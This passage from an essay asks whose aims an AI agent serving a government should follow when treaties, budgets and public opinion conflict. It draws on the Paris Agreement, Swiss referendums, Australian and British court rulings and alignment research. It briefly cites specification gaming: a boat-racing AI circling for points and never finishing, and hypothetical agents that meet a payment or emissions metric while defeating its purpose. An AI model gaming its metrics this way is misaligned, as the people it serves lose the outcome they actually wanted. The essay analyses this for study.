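The legal position of the United States on the Paris Agreement lagged behind the wishes of its president. Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, but it remained a party until 77 days before the end of his first term. Biden accepted "every article and clause" of the agreement on his first day in office (Biden, 2021, *Acceptance on Behalf of the United States of America*), but the country remained outside it for another 30 days. An AI agent that took its aims from the treaties in force would have followed Obama's commitment for most of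 Trump's first term, and Trump's withdrawal for the first month of Biden's.

These delays are deliberate. Other countries plan around a treaty, so its rules stop a party from leaving overnight, and a state normally stays bound when its government changes. This gives the state good reason to honour the treaty in the meantime, but it is not evidence that the president wants to. An official who asked an AI agent in mid-2025 to serve "the government's aims" on climate would have been working for a president who had rejected the agreement and a state that still belonged to it.

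The history of the wider climate convention shows disagreement between branches of government as well as between presidents. The United States ratified the convention in 1992 with the Senate's consent, as C2ES's *Paris Climate Agreement Q&A* (2021) notes. President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but the Senate opposed ratification and his successor rejected the treaty, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. Trump's withdrawal from the convention takes effect only on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so the United States remains bound until then by a treaty he has renounced.

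Neither appeals to the national interest nor election results settle whether Biden or Trump spoke for the country. Trump's review was meant to remove agreements that harmed American interests, but Simon Stiell, who heads the UN's climate secretariat, replied that the convention and the Paris Agreement are "entirely in its national interests", in UNFCCC's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026). Voters elected Biden in 2020 and Trump in 2024, but they were also weighing the economy, immigration and much else, so neither result was a verdict on the climate treaties.

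### What citizens say they want

Unlike elections, surveys can ask about climate policy separately. For a study published in 2024, Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk used the 2021/2022 Gallup World Poll to question 129,902 people in 125 countries, which produce 96 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. According to the University of Bonn's *Global survey shows* (2024), interviewers questioned a random sample of residents aged 15 and over in each country, usually about 1,000 people, by telephone in rich countries and in person in poor ones.

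Of those surveyed, 89 per cent wanted their national government to do more about global warming, and 86 per cent thought that people in their country should try to fight it. Fewer, 69 per cent, said they would give 1 per cent of their own income. The researchers told Evans (2024), in *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*, that this share averaged 62 per cent in the richest fifth of countries.

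People also underestimated the share of their fellow citizens willing to give 1 per cent, by 26 percentage points on average. The survey did not test whether ministers make the same mistake. If they do, a government might hold back from policies that most voters would accept, and its conduct would then reflect a false belief about the public.

The figures are still stated preferences. People can tell an interviewer that they would give up 1 per cent of their income without having to do it, and some will say so to look generous. The researchers warn that general support is not the same as support for a specific policy, which depends on how fair and effective people think it is. In a separate American sample, they found that people who wanted more political action also tended to favour measures such as a carbon tax, but these were stated preferences too.

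Support can fall even when the next step is cheap. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which covers 63 countries, found average support for climate policies of 72 per cent, but only 57 per cent of people were willing to share climate information on social media. In Latvia the figure was 18 per cent. (Someone can want a carbon tax and still dislike posting about it, so this is not clear evidence of insincerity.)

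### What Swiss voters agreed to pay for

Switzerland is a harder test because its citizens vote directly on laws that would cost them money. The table shows three of their votes on climate proposals since 2021.

| Vote | Proposal | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | A new CO2 Act that would have raised charges on car fuel and air tickets | 48.4% |
| June 2023 | Net-zero emissions by 2050, with subsidies and no new taxes | 59.1% |
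| March 2026 | A climate fund costing 0.5 to 1 per cent of national output a year | 29.3% |

Voters therefore accepted the target and rejected two ways of paying for it. The fund's upper cost was close to the 1 per cent of income in the global survey, yet its support was less than half the survey average for rich countries. The comparison is loose because that average covers many countries and the fund was one scheme, but the difference is large enough to suggest that surveys overstate what people will accept once it has a cost.

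Higher turnout explains some of the difference between the 2023 and 2026 votes, but not all of it. About 42 per cent of the electorate voted on net zero, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss approve net-zero climate law* (2023), and 55.5 per cent voted on the fund, according to AFP's *Swiss vote down proposal for massive 'climate fund'* (2026). If the only change had been more opponents voting, the share of the whole electorate in favour would have stayed the same, but it fell from about 25 per cent to about 16 per cent.

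Even a referendum needs interpreting. Swiss Review's *Voters dash the government's climate policy hopes by rejecting the CO2 Act* reports that some young climate activists opposed the act in 2021 because they thought it too weak, so part of the No vote came from people who wanted stronger climate policy. The same ballot included two farming proposals, one of which would have ended subsidies for farms that use pesticides. These brought out rural voters in large numbers, and Keller (2021), in *The CO2 law is also rejected because of the strong mobilisation*, thinks this probably sank the climate law as well. The 2026 climate fund began as a popular initiative, a proposal that citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures. Swiss voters have accepted only 14 of 113 such initiatives this century, according to Rinscheid (2026), in *After the rejection of the climate fund*, so the margin of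 the fund's defeat is better evidence of what voters wanted than the defeat itself.

The Swiss results resemble the coalition's discursive dilemma. The 2023 law set the target and left most of the specific measures to later laws, so voters could accept the aim in one vote and reject a means in another. Each voter may have been consistent. Some may want net zero and think subsidies will achieve it, while others think it requires taxes and oppose it for that reason. Or many people may want net zero without paying for it. The vote totals can't distinguish these cases, but an AI system that served "the Swiss people" would have to treat them differently. If voters preferred subsidies, it should look for subsidies that work, but if they wanted net zero without paying for it, it would have to tell them that this isn't possible.

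None of this evidence includes future citizens. They will live with the climate that today's voters leave them and with any debt that today's governments take on to protect it. They have more reason than anyone to want the targets met. But nobody can ask them how much debt they would accept in return, so anyone who designs an AI system to serve them has to judge that for them.

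## How have courts decided whether a ratified treaty states the government's will?

Designers of an AI system for a government have to decide whose wishes it serves, and courts have had to settle a similar question for human officials. Suppose a statute leaves an official free to choose, a treaty the government has ratified favours one choice, and the department's own policy favours another. Judges have disagreed about whether the official should treat the treaty as a statement of what the government intends. Their reasoning was about human officials, so it applies to AI systems only by analogy.

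### Why a treaty may not bind officials at home

In many countries, a treaty in force binds the state in its dealings with other states, but domestic courts enforce the treaty's duties only after the legislature has written them into a statute. Until then, the treaty does not bind the state's own officials. Lawyers call this arrangement dualism because it treats international law and domestic law as two separate systems.

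In Australia and the United Kingdom, ministers make treaties and parliament makes law, so ratification alone does not change the law. If it did, ministers could bypass parliament by signing an agreement with foreign governments. Other countries are closer to monism, which treats international and domestic law as one system. Dutch courts, for example, can apply a treaty directly if its wording is precise enough. Dutch and Australian officials may therefore have quite different duties under the same treaty.

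Even under dualism, a treaty that parliament has not enacted can affect how judges read a statute. In the High Court of Australia's *Minister of State for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs v Ah Hin Teoh* (1995), Chief Justice Mason and Justice Deane said that courts should read an ambiguous statute to fit Australia's treaty obligations, because parliament "prima facie, intends to give effect" to them. Judges presume this intention without investigating what members of parliament wanted, and parliament can override the presumption with a clear statute. If a statute allowed the farm ministry to pay for "good land management", a judge might read those words as excluding the drainage of wet meadows, but could not do so if parliament had told the ministry to pay for drainage.

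### The Teoh case

Ah Hin Teoh, a Malaysian citizen, came to Australia in May 1988. Two months later he married Jean Lim, an Australian who had been his late brother's partner. She had four children, three of them his brother's, and the couple had three more. While Teoh was waiting for a decision on permanent residence, a court convicted him of importing and possessing heroin and sentenced him to six years in prison. The sentencing judge accepted that his wife's heroin addiction had contributed to his crimes.

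The immigration department's instructions required applicants to be "of good character", and an official refused Teoh's application because of his criminal record. A review panel recognised that the family faced "a very bleak and difficult future" but did not find this compelling enough to waive the policy. In February 1992 another official ordered his deportation.

By then Australia had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. Parliament had not enacted the convention, and the record contained no evidence that the officials had looked at it. They had followed the department's written policy, which put good character first.

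The High Court ruled for Teoh in April 1995, by four to one. Mason and Deane wrote that ratification was a "positive statement" by the executive to the world and to the Australian people that the government and its agencies would act in accordance with the convention, not a "merely platitudinous or ineffectual act". People could therefore have a "legitimate expectation" that officials would follow the convention, unless there were "statutory or executive indications to the contrary". Justice Toohey agreed. Teoh's family did not need to have heard of the convention, as long as the expectation was reasonable.

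Courts already used the idea of a legitimate expectation to stop officials from departing from a published policy without first hearing the people affected. Roberts, in *Minister of State for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs v Ah Hin Teoh*, points out that a minister's statement to parliament and even press releases had created such expectations, and argues that it would be inconsistent if ratifying a treaty could not do the same. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Legislation Committee's *Administrative Decisions (Effect of International Instruments) Bill 1995* (1995) nevertheless describes the ruling as a significant extension of the doctrine, because ratification had created an expectation without any considered statement of policy.

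The majority gave the treaty only modest force. Officials could still deport Teoh, but if they meant to decide without treating the children's interests as a primary consideration, they had to warn the family and let it argue against that. Mason and Deane criticised two judges of the lower court for also requiring officials to investigate the children's welfare, which they thought would bring the convention into Australian law "by the back door". The ruling therefore set a procedure for departing from a commitment. It did not require anyone to show that ministers actually wanted officials to apply the convention to deportations.

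Justice Gaudron, the fourth judge in the majority, relied mainly on the children's rights as Australian citizens. In her view, the convention mattered because it expressed something Australians already valued, and a treaty at odds with community values might create no expectation. An AI system that applied her approach to climate policy would have to determine whether the public shares the treaty's aims, so the surveys and referendums would matter more than the ratification.

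### A promise to whom?

Justice McHugh dissented, writing that ratification is "by its very nature, a statement to the international community". In his view, Australians may take note of the promise, but the government has not made it to them, and it is for parliament to decide how and when to carry it out at home.

He also thought the majority's rule was unworkable, because officials would have to comply with every relevant treaty or tell each affected person that they would not. Counsel for the minister had told the Court that Australia was a party to about 900 treaties, few of which parliament had enacted. Toohey had answered that a given treaty usually concerns only certain officials. That seems right for treaties on children's rights but less so for those on climate change, since almost any ministry can affect emissions.

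McHugh also objected that governments often regard treaty provisions as goals to reach over many years. This objection has more force for environmental targets than it had in Teoh's case. The children's convention applies to each decision about a child, so an official can tell whether a particular deportation complies with it. A target for 2030 applies to a national total, and one payment to drain a meadow is compatible with almost any total. The ruling would therefore be hard to apply to an official who handles one farm at a time. It would be easier to apply to an AI planning agent, because the agent sets all 40,000 payments together and can see whether their combined effect is to move the total towards the target.

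McHugh's critics accused him of excusing hypocrisy. Twomey (1995), in *Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs v Teoh*, quotes the law professor Margaret Allars, who asked whether Australia could have one policy "for international consumption" and a very different one at home. New Zealand's Court of Appeal had already called a similar argument from its own government unattractive because it implied that joining treaties was partly "window-dressing". Twomey adds that governments carry out most treaties through executive action rather than new legislation, so many treaties would have no effect at home if officials always waited for parliament.

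McHugh was right that a treaty is a promise to other states, but a promise to one person can also be evidence to others of what the promisor intends. If a shop owner tells her bank she will close the shop in June, her staff have good reason to believe it, although she has promised them nothing. They have less reason if they know she tells banks whatever will get her a loan. The strength of the majority's inference therefore depends on the government's reasons for ratifying, which vary from treaty to treaty.

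### The Australian government disowns the expectation

Within five weeks, on 10 May 1995, the foreign minister, Gareth Evans, and the attorney-general, Michael Lavarch, responded by announcing that "entering into an international treaty is not reason for raising any expectation" that officials will follow it, unless parliament has enacted the relevant provisions. They complained that the Court had given officials little guidance on which of some 920 treaties mattered to which decisions. In June the government introduced a Bill to the same effect, but it never became law.

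In the same statement, the ministers said that the government "remains fully committed to observing its treaty obligations". A government can intend to keep a treaty while refusing to let individuals use it against officials in court, perhaps because it wants to choose when and how to comply. The statement was therefore good evidence that ministers did not want the legal consequences of the ruling, but much weaker evidence that they did not want to protect the children of people facing deportation.

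The statement also raised the question of how specific a contrary indication must be. Allars doubted that the ministers could cancel every expectation at once, since they had not listed the treaties or the earlier policy statements they meant to override. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Legislation Committee disagreed and concluded that a later, inconsistent statement by the executive had removed any expectation that ratification had created. A ministry could face the same dispute if it told an AI agent to ignore all treaties that parliament had not enacted. The instruction would be clear, but an official who wrote it to avoid lawsuits might not have considered how it would affect the farm payments.

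Later judges weakened the Teoh ruling without formally overturning it. In 2003 the High Court of Australia decided the case of Lam, a man facing deportation. The immigration department had told him that it wished to contact the people caring for his children, but it never did. The judges found no unfairness, because Lam had already been able to say everything he wanted to. Although nobody in the case had directly attacked the Teoh ruling, Justices McHugh and Gummow questioned it. They found it a "curiosity" that officials need not consider an unenacted treaty when they exercise a power, yet must consider it to act fairly. They thought that courts should not add conditions to a power granted by parliament based on what ministers did abroad. They also noted that the official in Teoh's case had followed a specific policy and still lost.

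According to *A Prelude to the Demise of Teoh*, most of the judges then on the High Court appeared to have come to accept McHugh's view, but only in remarks that were not necessary to the decision. In 2012 four judges wrote that the phrase "legitimate expectation" "either adds nothing or poses more questions than it answers" and that courts should disregard it, as AUSPUBLAW's *Refashioning Legitimate Expectations* (2015) recounts. The Court again called the concept unnecessary and unhelpful in 2015, according to LSJ's *The latest from the High Court March 2016* (2016), though it ruled in favour of the man who complained of unfair treatment. These later criticisms concern a legal phrase and do not establish that ratification is no evidence of a government's intentions. But anyone who relied on the Teoh ruling in an Australian court today would probably have a weak case.

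### The Heathrow case

The British courts considered the Paris Agreement in a case about Heathrow airport. In June 2018 the transport secretary adopted a national policy statement in favour of a third runway there, after the House of Commons approved it. The Planning Act 2008 requires such a statement to explain how it takes account of "Government policy" on climate change. The transport department assessed the runway against the target then in British law, an 80 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. The campaign groups Friends of the Earth and Plan B Earth argued that the department should also have considered the Paris temperature goal, because the United Kingdom had ratified the agreement in November 2016.

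The claimants lost in the High Court and won in the Court of Appeal in February 2020. The appeal judges gave the words "Government policy" their ordinary meaning. They held that the Paris commitment was government policy because the United Kingdom had ratified the agreement in a "solemn act" and because two ministers had affirmed it in parliament. They also concluded that the transport secretary had accepted mistaken legal advice that he had to disregard the agreement.

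*Climate change and nationally significant infrastructure projects* (Mitchell, 2020) emphasises how little the Court of Appeal demanded. The court suspended the policy statement only until the transport secretary had reviewed it with the Paris commitments in mind, after which he could still have supported the runway. It did not forbid the runway or order ministers to avoid decisions that might conflict with the treaty. As in Teoh's case, the government had to take notice of its commitment before departing from it.

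The government did not appeal, but the airport's owner did. The transport secretary was not represented at the hearing, so the judges had to decide what the government's policy had been without hearing from the government. Ministers may have been content to lose, since the prime minister by then, Boris Johnson, had long opposed the runway. An observer could read the decision not to appeal as support for the Paris commitment, as dislike of the runway, or as a wish to leave the legal costs to someone else.

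The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in December 2020. In *R (FoE Ltd) v Transport Secretary* (2020), Lord Hodge and Lord Sales read "Government policy" narrowly, to mean carefully formulated written statements that the relevant departments have cleared across government. They reasoned that a wider reading would force civil servants to search parliamentary debates and press statements for anything that might count as policy, and that parliament could not have meant to set such a "bear trap for ministers". At least, a statement had to be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualification, a test the judges took from British case law on legitimate expectations. The two ministers' remarks failed this test because they did not mention the temperature goal and left open how net zero would become law.

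The judges also rejected the argument from ratification. They called ratification "an act on the international plane", which creates obligations that continue whichever government is in office but does not commit the government in domestic law to perform them. It is also qualified, because nobody knows at the time of ratification what laws will follow. This contradicts the majority in Teoh's case. But the passage carries less authority than its wording suggests, because the campaign groups had given up the point and no one argued the other side.

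The Supreme Court rejected the airport owner's argument that, because parliament had fixed the emissions target, the government could have no other climate policy. The judges reasoned that a government may have a settled policy of asking parliament for a tougher target, but in June 2018 the government had no such policy. Its official climate advisers had told it in 2016 that the Paris Agreement was more ambitious than the British target but that it should not set a new one yet. The judges also accepted that the transport secretary had considered the agreement and had reasonably decided that existing law covered it well enough for the time being.

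A year after he adopted the statement, parliament replaced the 80 per cent target with net zero. In 2018, the ratified treaty was therefore a better guide to future British climate law than the existing target was. This is only one example, but it shows that a commitment can help observers predict future policy even when a court is right that it isn't yet policy.

The farm ministry's promise might do better under the Supreme Court's test than the Paris Agreement did. Making the promise at a United Nations conference would not be enough, but the government repeated it in its national biodiversity strategy, a formal written statement that gives a clear figure of 150 million. It would still be doubtful whether the relevant departments had cleared the strategy, since the environment ministry drafted it and the agriculture and finance ministries may only have observed.

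Lord Hodge and Lord Sales, however, were only interpreting two words in one statute, and they wanted a definition that busy officials could apply. An AI system can search every ministerial speech in minutes, so searching is less of a burden for it. It would still have to decide which speeches counted, and a narrow test keeps it from treating one minister's enthusiasm as a decision by the whole government.

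### Breaking a treaty does not rewrite it

The Australian and British rulings concern what people can claim in their own country's courts. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the rules between states. Some countries, including the United States, have never ratified it, but international courts treat its main rules as customary law that binds every state.

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state can't use its domestic law to justify a failure to perform. This applies even to dualist states, where a treaty doesn't become domestic law until parliament enacts it. If parliament never does, officials may be free to ignore the treaty at home while the state is in breach of it towards other states.

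Conduct can affect what a treaty means only in limited circumstances. Article 31(3)(b) allows an interpreter to consider how the parties have applied a treaty if their practice "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". Suppose a treaty requires states to report oil spills "promptly". If all the parties report within 30 days for twenty years, and all accept this as prompt, their practice is good evidence that 30 days is soon enough. If half report after a year and the others protest, the practice shows only that the late half are in breach.

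Missed environmental targets look much more like the second case, because governments that admit they are falling short of a target are still treating it as the standard. In Yerevan, governments admitted that they were off course for the Kunming-Montreal targets, but they did not claim that the targets meant something easier. The Kunming-Montreal framework is not a treaty, so the Vienna rules do not apply to it directly, but the same reasoning carries over.

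A state that no longer wants a treaty has to say so formally. It can leave on the treaty's terms or with the consent of all the other parties, and it needs their agreement to change the text. The Paris Agreement requires written notice and a year's wait, a procedure the United States has followed twice. A serious breach may entitle other parties to suspend a treaty, but it doesn't end the treaty. Lawyers still debate whether consistent practice by every party could change a treaty's terms. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission recommended presuming that states which apply a treaty in a certain way intend to interpret it, not amend it.

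These rules make it easy to establish that a government is still bound, and they deliberately ignore whether it still wants to be.

### What the International Court of Justice added

In its July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice interpreted the Paris Agreement as more demanding because of wording that governments had later agreed on. At climate conferences after 2015, the parties adopted decisions that put more weight on 1.5 °C than on 2 °C, and the Court concluded that the lower limit had become their agreed primary goal. Ten years of inadequate policies, by contrast, had not lowered the goal.

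The Court's standard for climate plans also favors declared aims. Each party must do its utmost, so a government can't defend a weak plan by saying it accurately reflects how little the government wants to do.

The Court treats a state's conduct as evidence of a breach. It said that a state may act unlawfully by failing to protect the climate from emissions, and that this failure can include fossil fuel production, exploration licences and fossil fuel subsidies. Under revealed preference theory, the same subsidies are evidence that the government wanted them. Both interpretations can be correct, because a state can want something that it has a duty not to do. But an AI system that knew about the opinion could not treat a subsidy as lawful just because the government had clearly chosen it.

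Leaving the Paris Agreement does not end all of a state's climate duties either. The Court found that customary law obliges all states, including those outside the climate treaties, to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. The United States no longer has to maintain an NDC, but in the Court's view it still has to use due diligence. If a US official asked an AI agent to serve the government's aims, the agent would now give quite different answers depending on whether it looked for the government's wishes or its obligations.

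### Courts that ordered governments to do more

Several European courts have ruled against governments over weak climate policy. The table gives the legal basis for each of the three best-known rulings. The judges did not directly enforce the Paris Agreement in any of them.

| Case | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, 2019) | The rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights (Articles 2 and 8) | The state had to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020 |
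| *Neubauer* (German Federal Constitutional Court, 2021) | Constitutional freedoms, together with the state's duty to protect the natural foundations of life (Article 20a) | The legislature had to set out emission cuts after 2030, so as not to leave too much of the burden until later |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024) | The right to private and family life (Article 8) | Switzerland had violated the right, because its climate law had serious gaps and it had missed earlier targets |

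In the Dutch case, international climate commitments still helped the judges decide how large a cut in emissions the human rights duty required. The government had itself aimed for a 30 per cent cut until 2011, and the Supreme Court found that it had not properly explained why a smaller cut was now enough. The old target was evidence of what the government had once thought necessary, whether or not later ministers still wanted it.

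The German judges came closest to treating the Paris goal as the state's own will. Parliament had written the temperature goal into its climate statute, and the Constitutional Court accepted this as parliament's way of making the constitutional duty specific. The court relied on a domestic statute where the Australian majority had relied on ratification, so judges in a dualist country with a strong enough constitution could also use this reasoning.

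In the Swiss case, part of the gap in the law arose because voters rejected the CO2 Act in 2021. The European Court of Human Rights answered that democracy can't be reduced to following the majority's will in disregard of the rule of law. It could therefore find a violation without determining what the Swiss people wanted. In January 2026 a court in The Hague likewise relied on human rights when it found that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change.

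A court order also makes later conduct harder to interpret. The Dutch government fought the *Urgenda* case to the Supreme Court and then adopted further measures. By the end of 2020, emissions were about a quarter below their 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. An AI system that inferred the government's wishes from those measures would mistake compliance with the order for what the government wanted.

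How a government reacts to losing a case can be better evidence of what it wants than the ruling. In June 2024 the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough to comply with the judgment against it. Germany's parliament responded to its own defeat within months. The judges had required only a plan for emissions cuts after 2030, but parliament also raised the 2030 target from a 55 to a 65 per cent cut. That is fairly good evidence that the governing parties wanted stronger climate policy, or at least that they thought voters did, with an election due that September.

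## What do theories of alignment say a system should follow?

The designer of an AI agent has to work out what the government wants, because the agent needs a goal, whereas a court can find that a government broke a duty without settling that question. Alignment researchers have proposed several kinds of goal, but mostly with one person and one assistant in mind, so applying their ideas to a state takes some work.

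### Six options for the farm ministry

Gabriel lists six things an AI system might follow, and they lead to quite different answers when a government's commitments and conduct conflict. The table applies the list to the case of the official who asks for farm payments "in line with the government's aims".

| What the agent follows | What it would take as the government's aim |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Whatever the words of the request point to, which may be nothing definite |
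| Intentions | What the official meant, or what the ministers above the official meant |
| Revealed preferences | Harmful payments of 360 million or more, as in the latest budget |
| Informed preferences | The sum ministers would choose if they were rational and knew the consequences |
| Interests | The sum that would be best for the country, whether or not any minister favours it |
| Values | The sum the government morally ought to pay, by the standards of some person or society |

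A promise has no row of its own, though it can be evidence of an intention or a moral reason to pay less.

Following instructions literally might favour the promise, because national strategies often have a heading such as "our aims" and budgets usually don't. An agent that searched for the official's exact word could therefore come back with 150 million, which probably no one in the agriculture ministry meant. Gabriel's example of excessive literalism is a boat-racing game in which an AI system, trained to maximise its score, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Similarly, an agent scored on how many payments it sends out on time could neglect the meadows.

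Intentions are more promising. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an intention is part of a larger plan, which people leave partly blank and fill in later. The ministry's promise looks like such a plan, since it gives a figure for 2030 but none for the years before. An agent could treat the annual budgets as ministers filling in those years. But this interpretation gets less plausible each year, because the remaining cut has grown from 150 million to 210 million.

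An agent that follows informed preferences would have to correct the choices it observes for what the government didn't know. Suppose ministers don't know that the drained meadows add 100 million a year to flood damage in the towns downstream. The agent could try to estimate what ministers would have paid farmers if they had known. The answer depends on how much they care about those towns, which better information doesn't determine. Gabriel makes the same point by citing David Hume, who held that a fully informed and rational person can still pursue any end, including a harmful one.

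An agent that served the country's interests could avoid this problem, but it might choose 80 million, a figure found in neither the promise nor the budgets. It would then be governing the country rather than helping a government do so. Gabriel also notes that anyone taking an interest-based approach has to decide whose interests count, and whether they include those of animals and people not yet born. Those choices could easily determine the result for farm payments.

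Gabriel prefers the last option, values, partly because it can combine the others. A system could follow its principal's directions within moral limits, such as a rule against harming other people. The two difficulties he sees are choosing the values and deciding who has the right to choose them. A government is better able to handle the second than a crowd of individual users, because it already has procedures for choosing among values, such as elections and votes in parliament. But official procedures produced both the promise and the budgets.

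### Applying Gabriel's objections to budgets

Inferring a government's preferences from its conduct is hard, and Gabriel doubts that an agent should act on those preferences even if it could infer them. People choose things that harm them because they are misinformed or addicted, or because they give too little weight to the future. They also have preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they are entitled to, as Amartya Sen observed.

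The first objection changes when the chooser is a government. A smoker damages her own lungs, but the ministers who approve drainage payments mostly don't live in the towns that flood, so their choice may be rational for them. This strengthens the case against copying it, because nobody can defend the payments by saying that people are free to harm themselves.

Budgets can also reflect preferences about other people. If ministers send more money to districts that voted for them, an agent that learned from past payments would learn to give less to the districts that didn't. It might do this more consistently than the ministers had, without anyone telling it to.

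Sen's point about low expectations also applies to ministries. Suppose the environment ministry asks for 50 million for wetlands five years in a row, and the finance ministry refuses each time. In the sixth year, the environment ministry asks for 5 million and gets it. An agent that sees this modest request met in full could conclude that the government has all the wetland spending it wants.

Gabriel adds that behaviour reveals preferences only for situations people have faced, which leaves out most emergencies. Three budgets passed in ordinary years are weak evidence of what ministers would want in a drought.

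His most basic objection is that it isn't clear why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI system does. This objection is strong against purchase histories, but a budget has its own authority because Parliament passed it, and officials must obey it whether or not it reveals anyone's preferences. An agent therefore has good reason to respect the budget's legal limits, but much less reason to infer a deeper aim from it and extend the trend to 380 million next year.

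### Evidence from social media

The best-studied systems that follow revealed preferences choose what people see online. They usually favour whatever keeps people reading, watching or clicking, which companies call engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of what can go wrong. In the model, the platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. Each user has both impulsive and considered preferences, which may conflict over whether to keep using the platform.

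A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. A woman opens a video app at bedtime. The first video is worth 5 to her, and each one after that is worth -1, because she would rather be asleep. After each video, there is some chance she starts another without thinking.

| Chance of starting another video | Average videos per visit | Average value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
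| 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | −4 |

A platform that measured only viewing time would think it was making her steadily happier. In the last row she would be better off without the app, and if she realises this she will delete it and her viewing time will drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where changes can raise engagement for a long time before users suddenly quit. More engagement can also be a good sign, if people are staying because the videos have got better. The platform can't tell from viewing time alone which kind of change it has made.

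In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's engagement-based algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted to see. They collected the tweets the algorithm had placed at the top of 806 users' feeds, together with the newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then rated the tweets, including whether they wanted to see more like them. Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent were hostile to a political out-group, compared with 38 per cent. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, even though Twitter's own tests had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

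The researchers also sorted the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This third feed had less angry, partisan and hostile content than the engagement-based one, but partisan tweets fell mostly because it dropped tweets by people on the other political side. Hostility fell mainly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side continued. Milli and colleagues warn that sorting by stated preference could therefore reinforce what people already believe. The third feed also didn't significantly change how readers felt about either political group, compared with the engagement-based feed.

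This is decent evidence that following people's behaviour can serve them badly by their own account, but weaker evidence that following their statements would serve them well. The third feed only reordered about twenty tweets per person, and nobody used it for a month. Its bias also weakens the evidence, because people's stated preferences partly reflected a wish to be left unchallenged. A government's declared aims may have a similar bias. National climate targets normally count only emissions inside the country's borders, so an agent pursuing such a target could meet it by moving a steelworks abroad.

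### Is a government like a user who can't stop scrolling?

Ministers who renew last year's payments because the deadline is close are in some ways like someone who lets the next video play. A promise they made in a calmer moment may better reflect what they care about.

But many lapses by governments are deliberate, unlike impulsive scrolling. A parliament may debate a budget for weeks, with opponents pointing out which promise it breaks, and then vote for it anyway. The promise itself may have been impulsive, if a minister agreed to the figure at four in the morning on the last day of a summit.

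In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's impulsive and considered sides belong to the same person, who enjoys the videos and loses sleep watching them, so it is reasonable to let her considered side decide. In the farm ministry's case, the promise came from the environment ministry and the budgets from the finance ministry, and different people gain from each. An agent that treated the environment ministry as the government's considered side and the finance ministry as its impulsive side would be taking part in a political argument.

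The analogy also leaves out those who received the promise. A Twitter user who asks for fewer angry tweets and then reads them lets nobody down, but a government makes its promise to other states, some of which may have cut their own farm payments in return. This is a reason for an AI system to give the promise weight even if the government no longer wants to keep it. However, the reason concerns what the government owes, so it belongs under values on Gabriel's list, and no study of users' preferences can show how strong it is.

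### Norms for a system in public service

Some researchers think AI systems shouldn't be aligned with preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach, in which a system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences, and a system aligned with many people satisfies some aggregate of their preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, revise them as they learn, and sometimes face options they can't rank. A list of preferences also doesn't show which of them are acceptable.

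One proposal is that a system should follow norms suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. The main example is a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help someone harm them.

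Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already do something like this. Companies train language models partly on ratings from human reviewers, who usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. Similarly, officials who rated an agent's draft payment plans could teach it what a competent plan looks like without revealing what the government wants.

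A public servant's role differs from an assistant's. Under Britain's Civil Service Code, officials must act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and serve whichever government is in office. Under norms like these, the farm agent should treat similar farms alike, stay within the law, give frank advice, and keep a record that auditors can follow. It should not hide the conflict between the promise and the budgets. These norms are fairly easy to defend to both ministries, because each can accept them without giving up its preferred figure.

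They don't give a figure either. Without a new decision from ministers, a human official would normally apply existing policy and refer the question upwards, which in practice leaves the payments near 360 million. Someone who thinks the promise should prevail could reasonably object that a norm of neutrality has favoured the government's current conduct.

It also matters who negotiates the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a system that could reproduce copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but there is a good case for giving the copyright holders a veto, since the copying is at their expense. The towns downstream of the meadows and the other parties to the government's international agreements could claim a similar veto over drainage payments. If those other parties joined the negotiation, the promise would have much stronger advocates. Farmers, ministries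 and taxpayers negotiating among themselves might barely mention it.

A government can also rewrite the norms of a public role. Until 2015, Britain's Ministerial Code said that ministers' duty to comply with the law included international law and treaty obligations. The government removed those words that year, and a later government restored the reference to international law in 2024. An agent trained to act as a good British official would have learned somewhat different norms depending on when it was trained.

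### Aspirations and flaws

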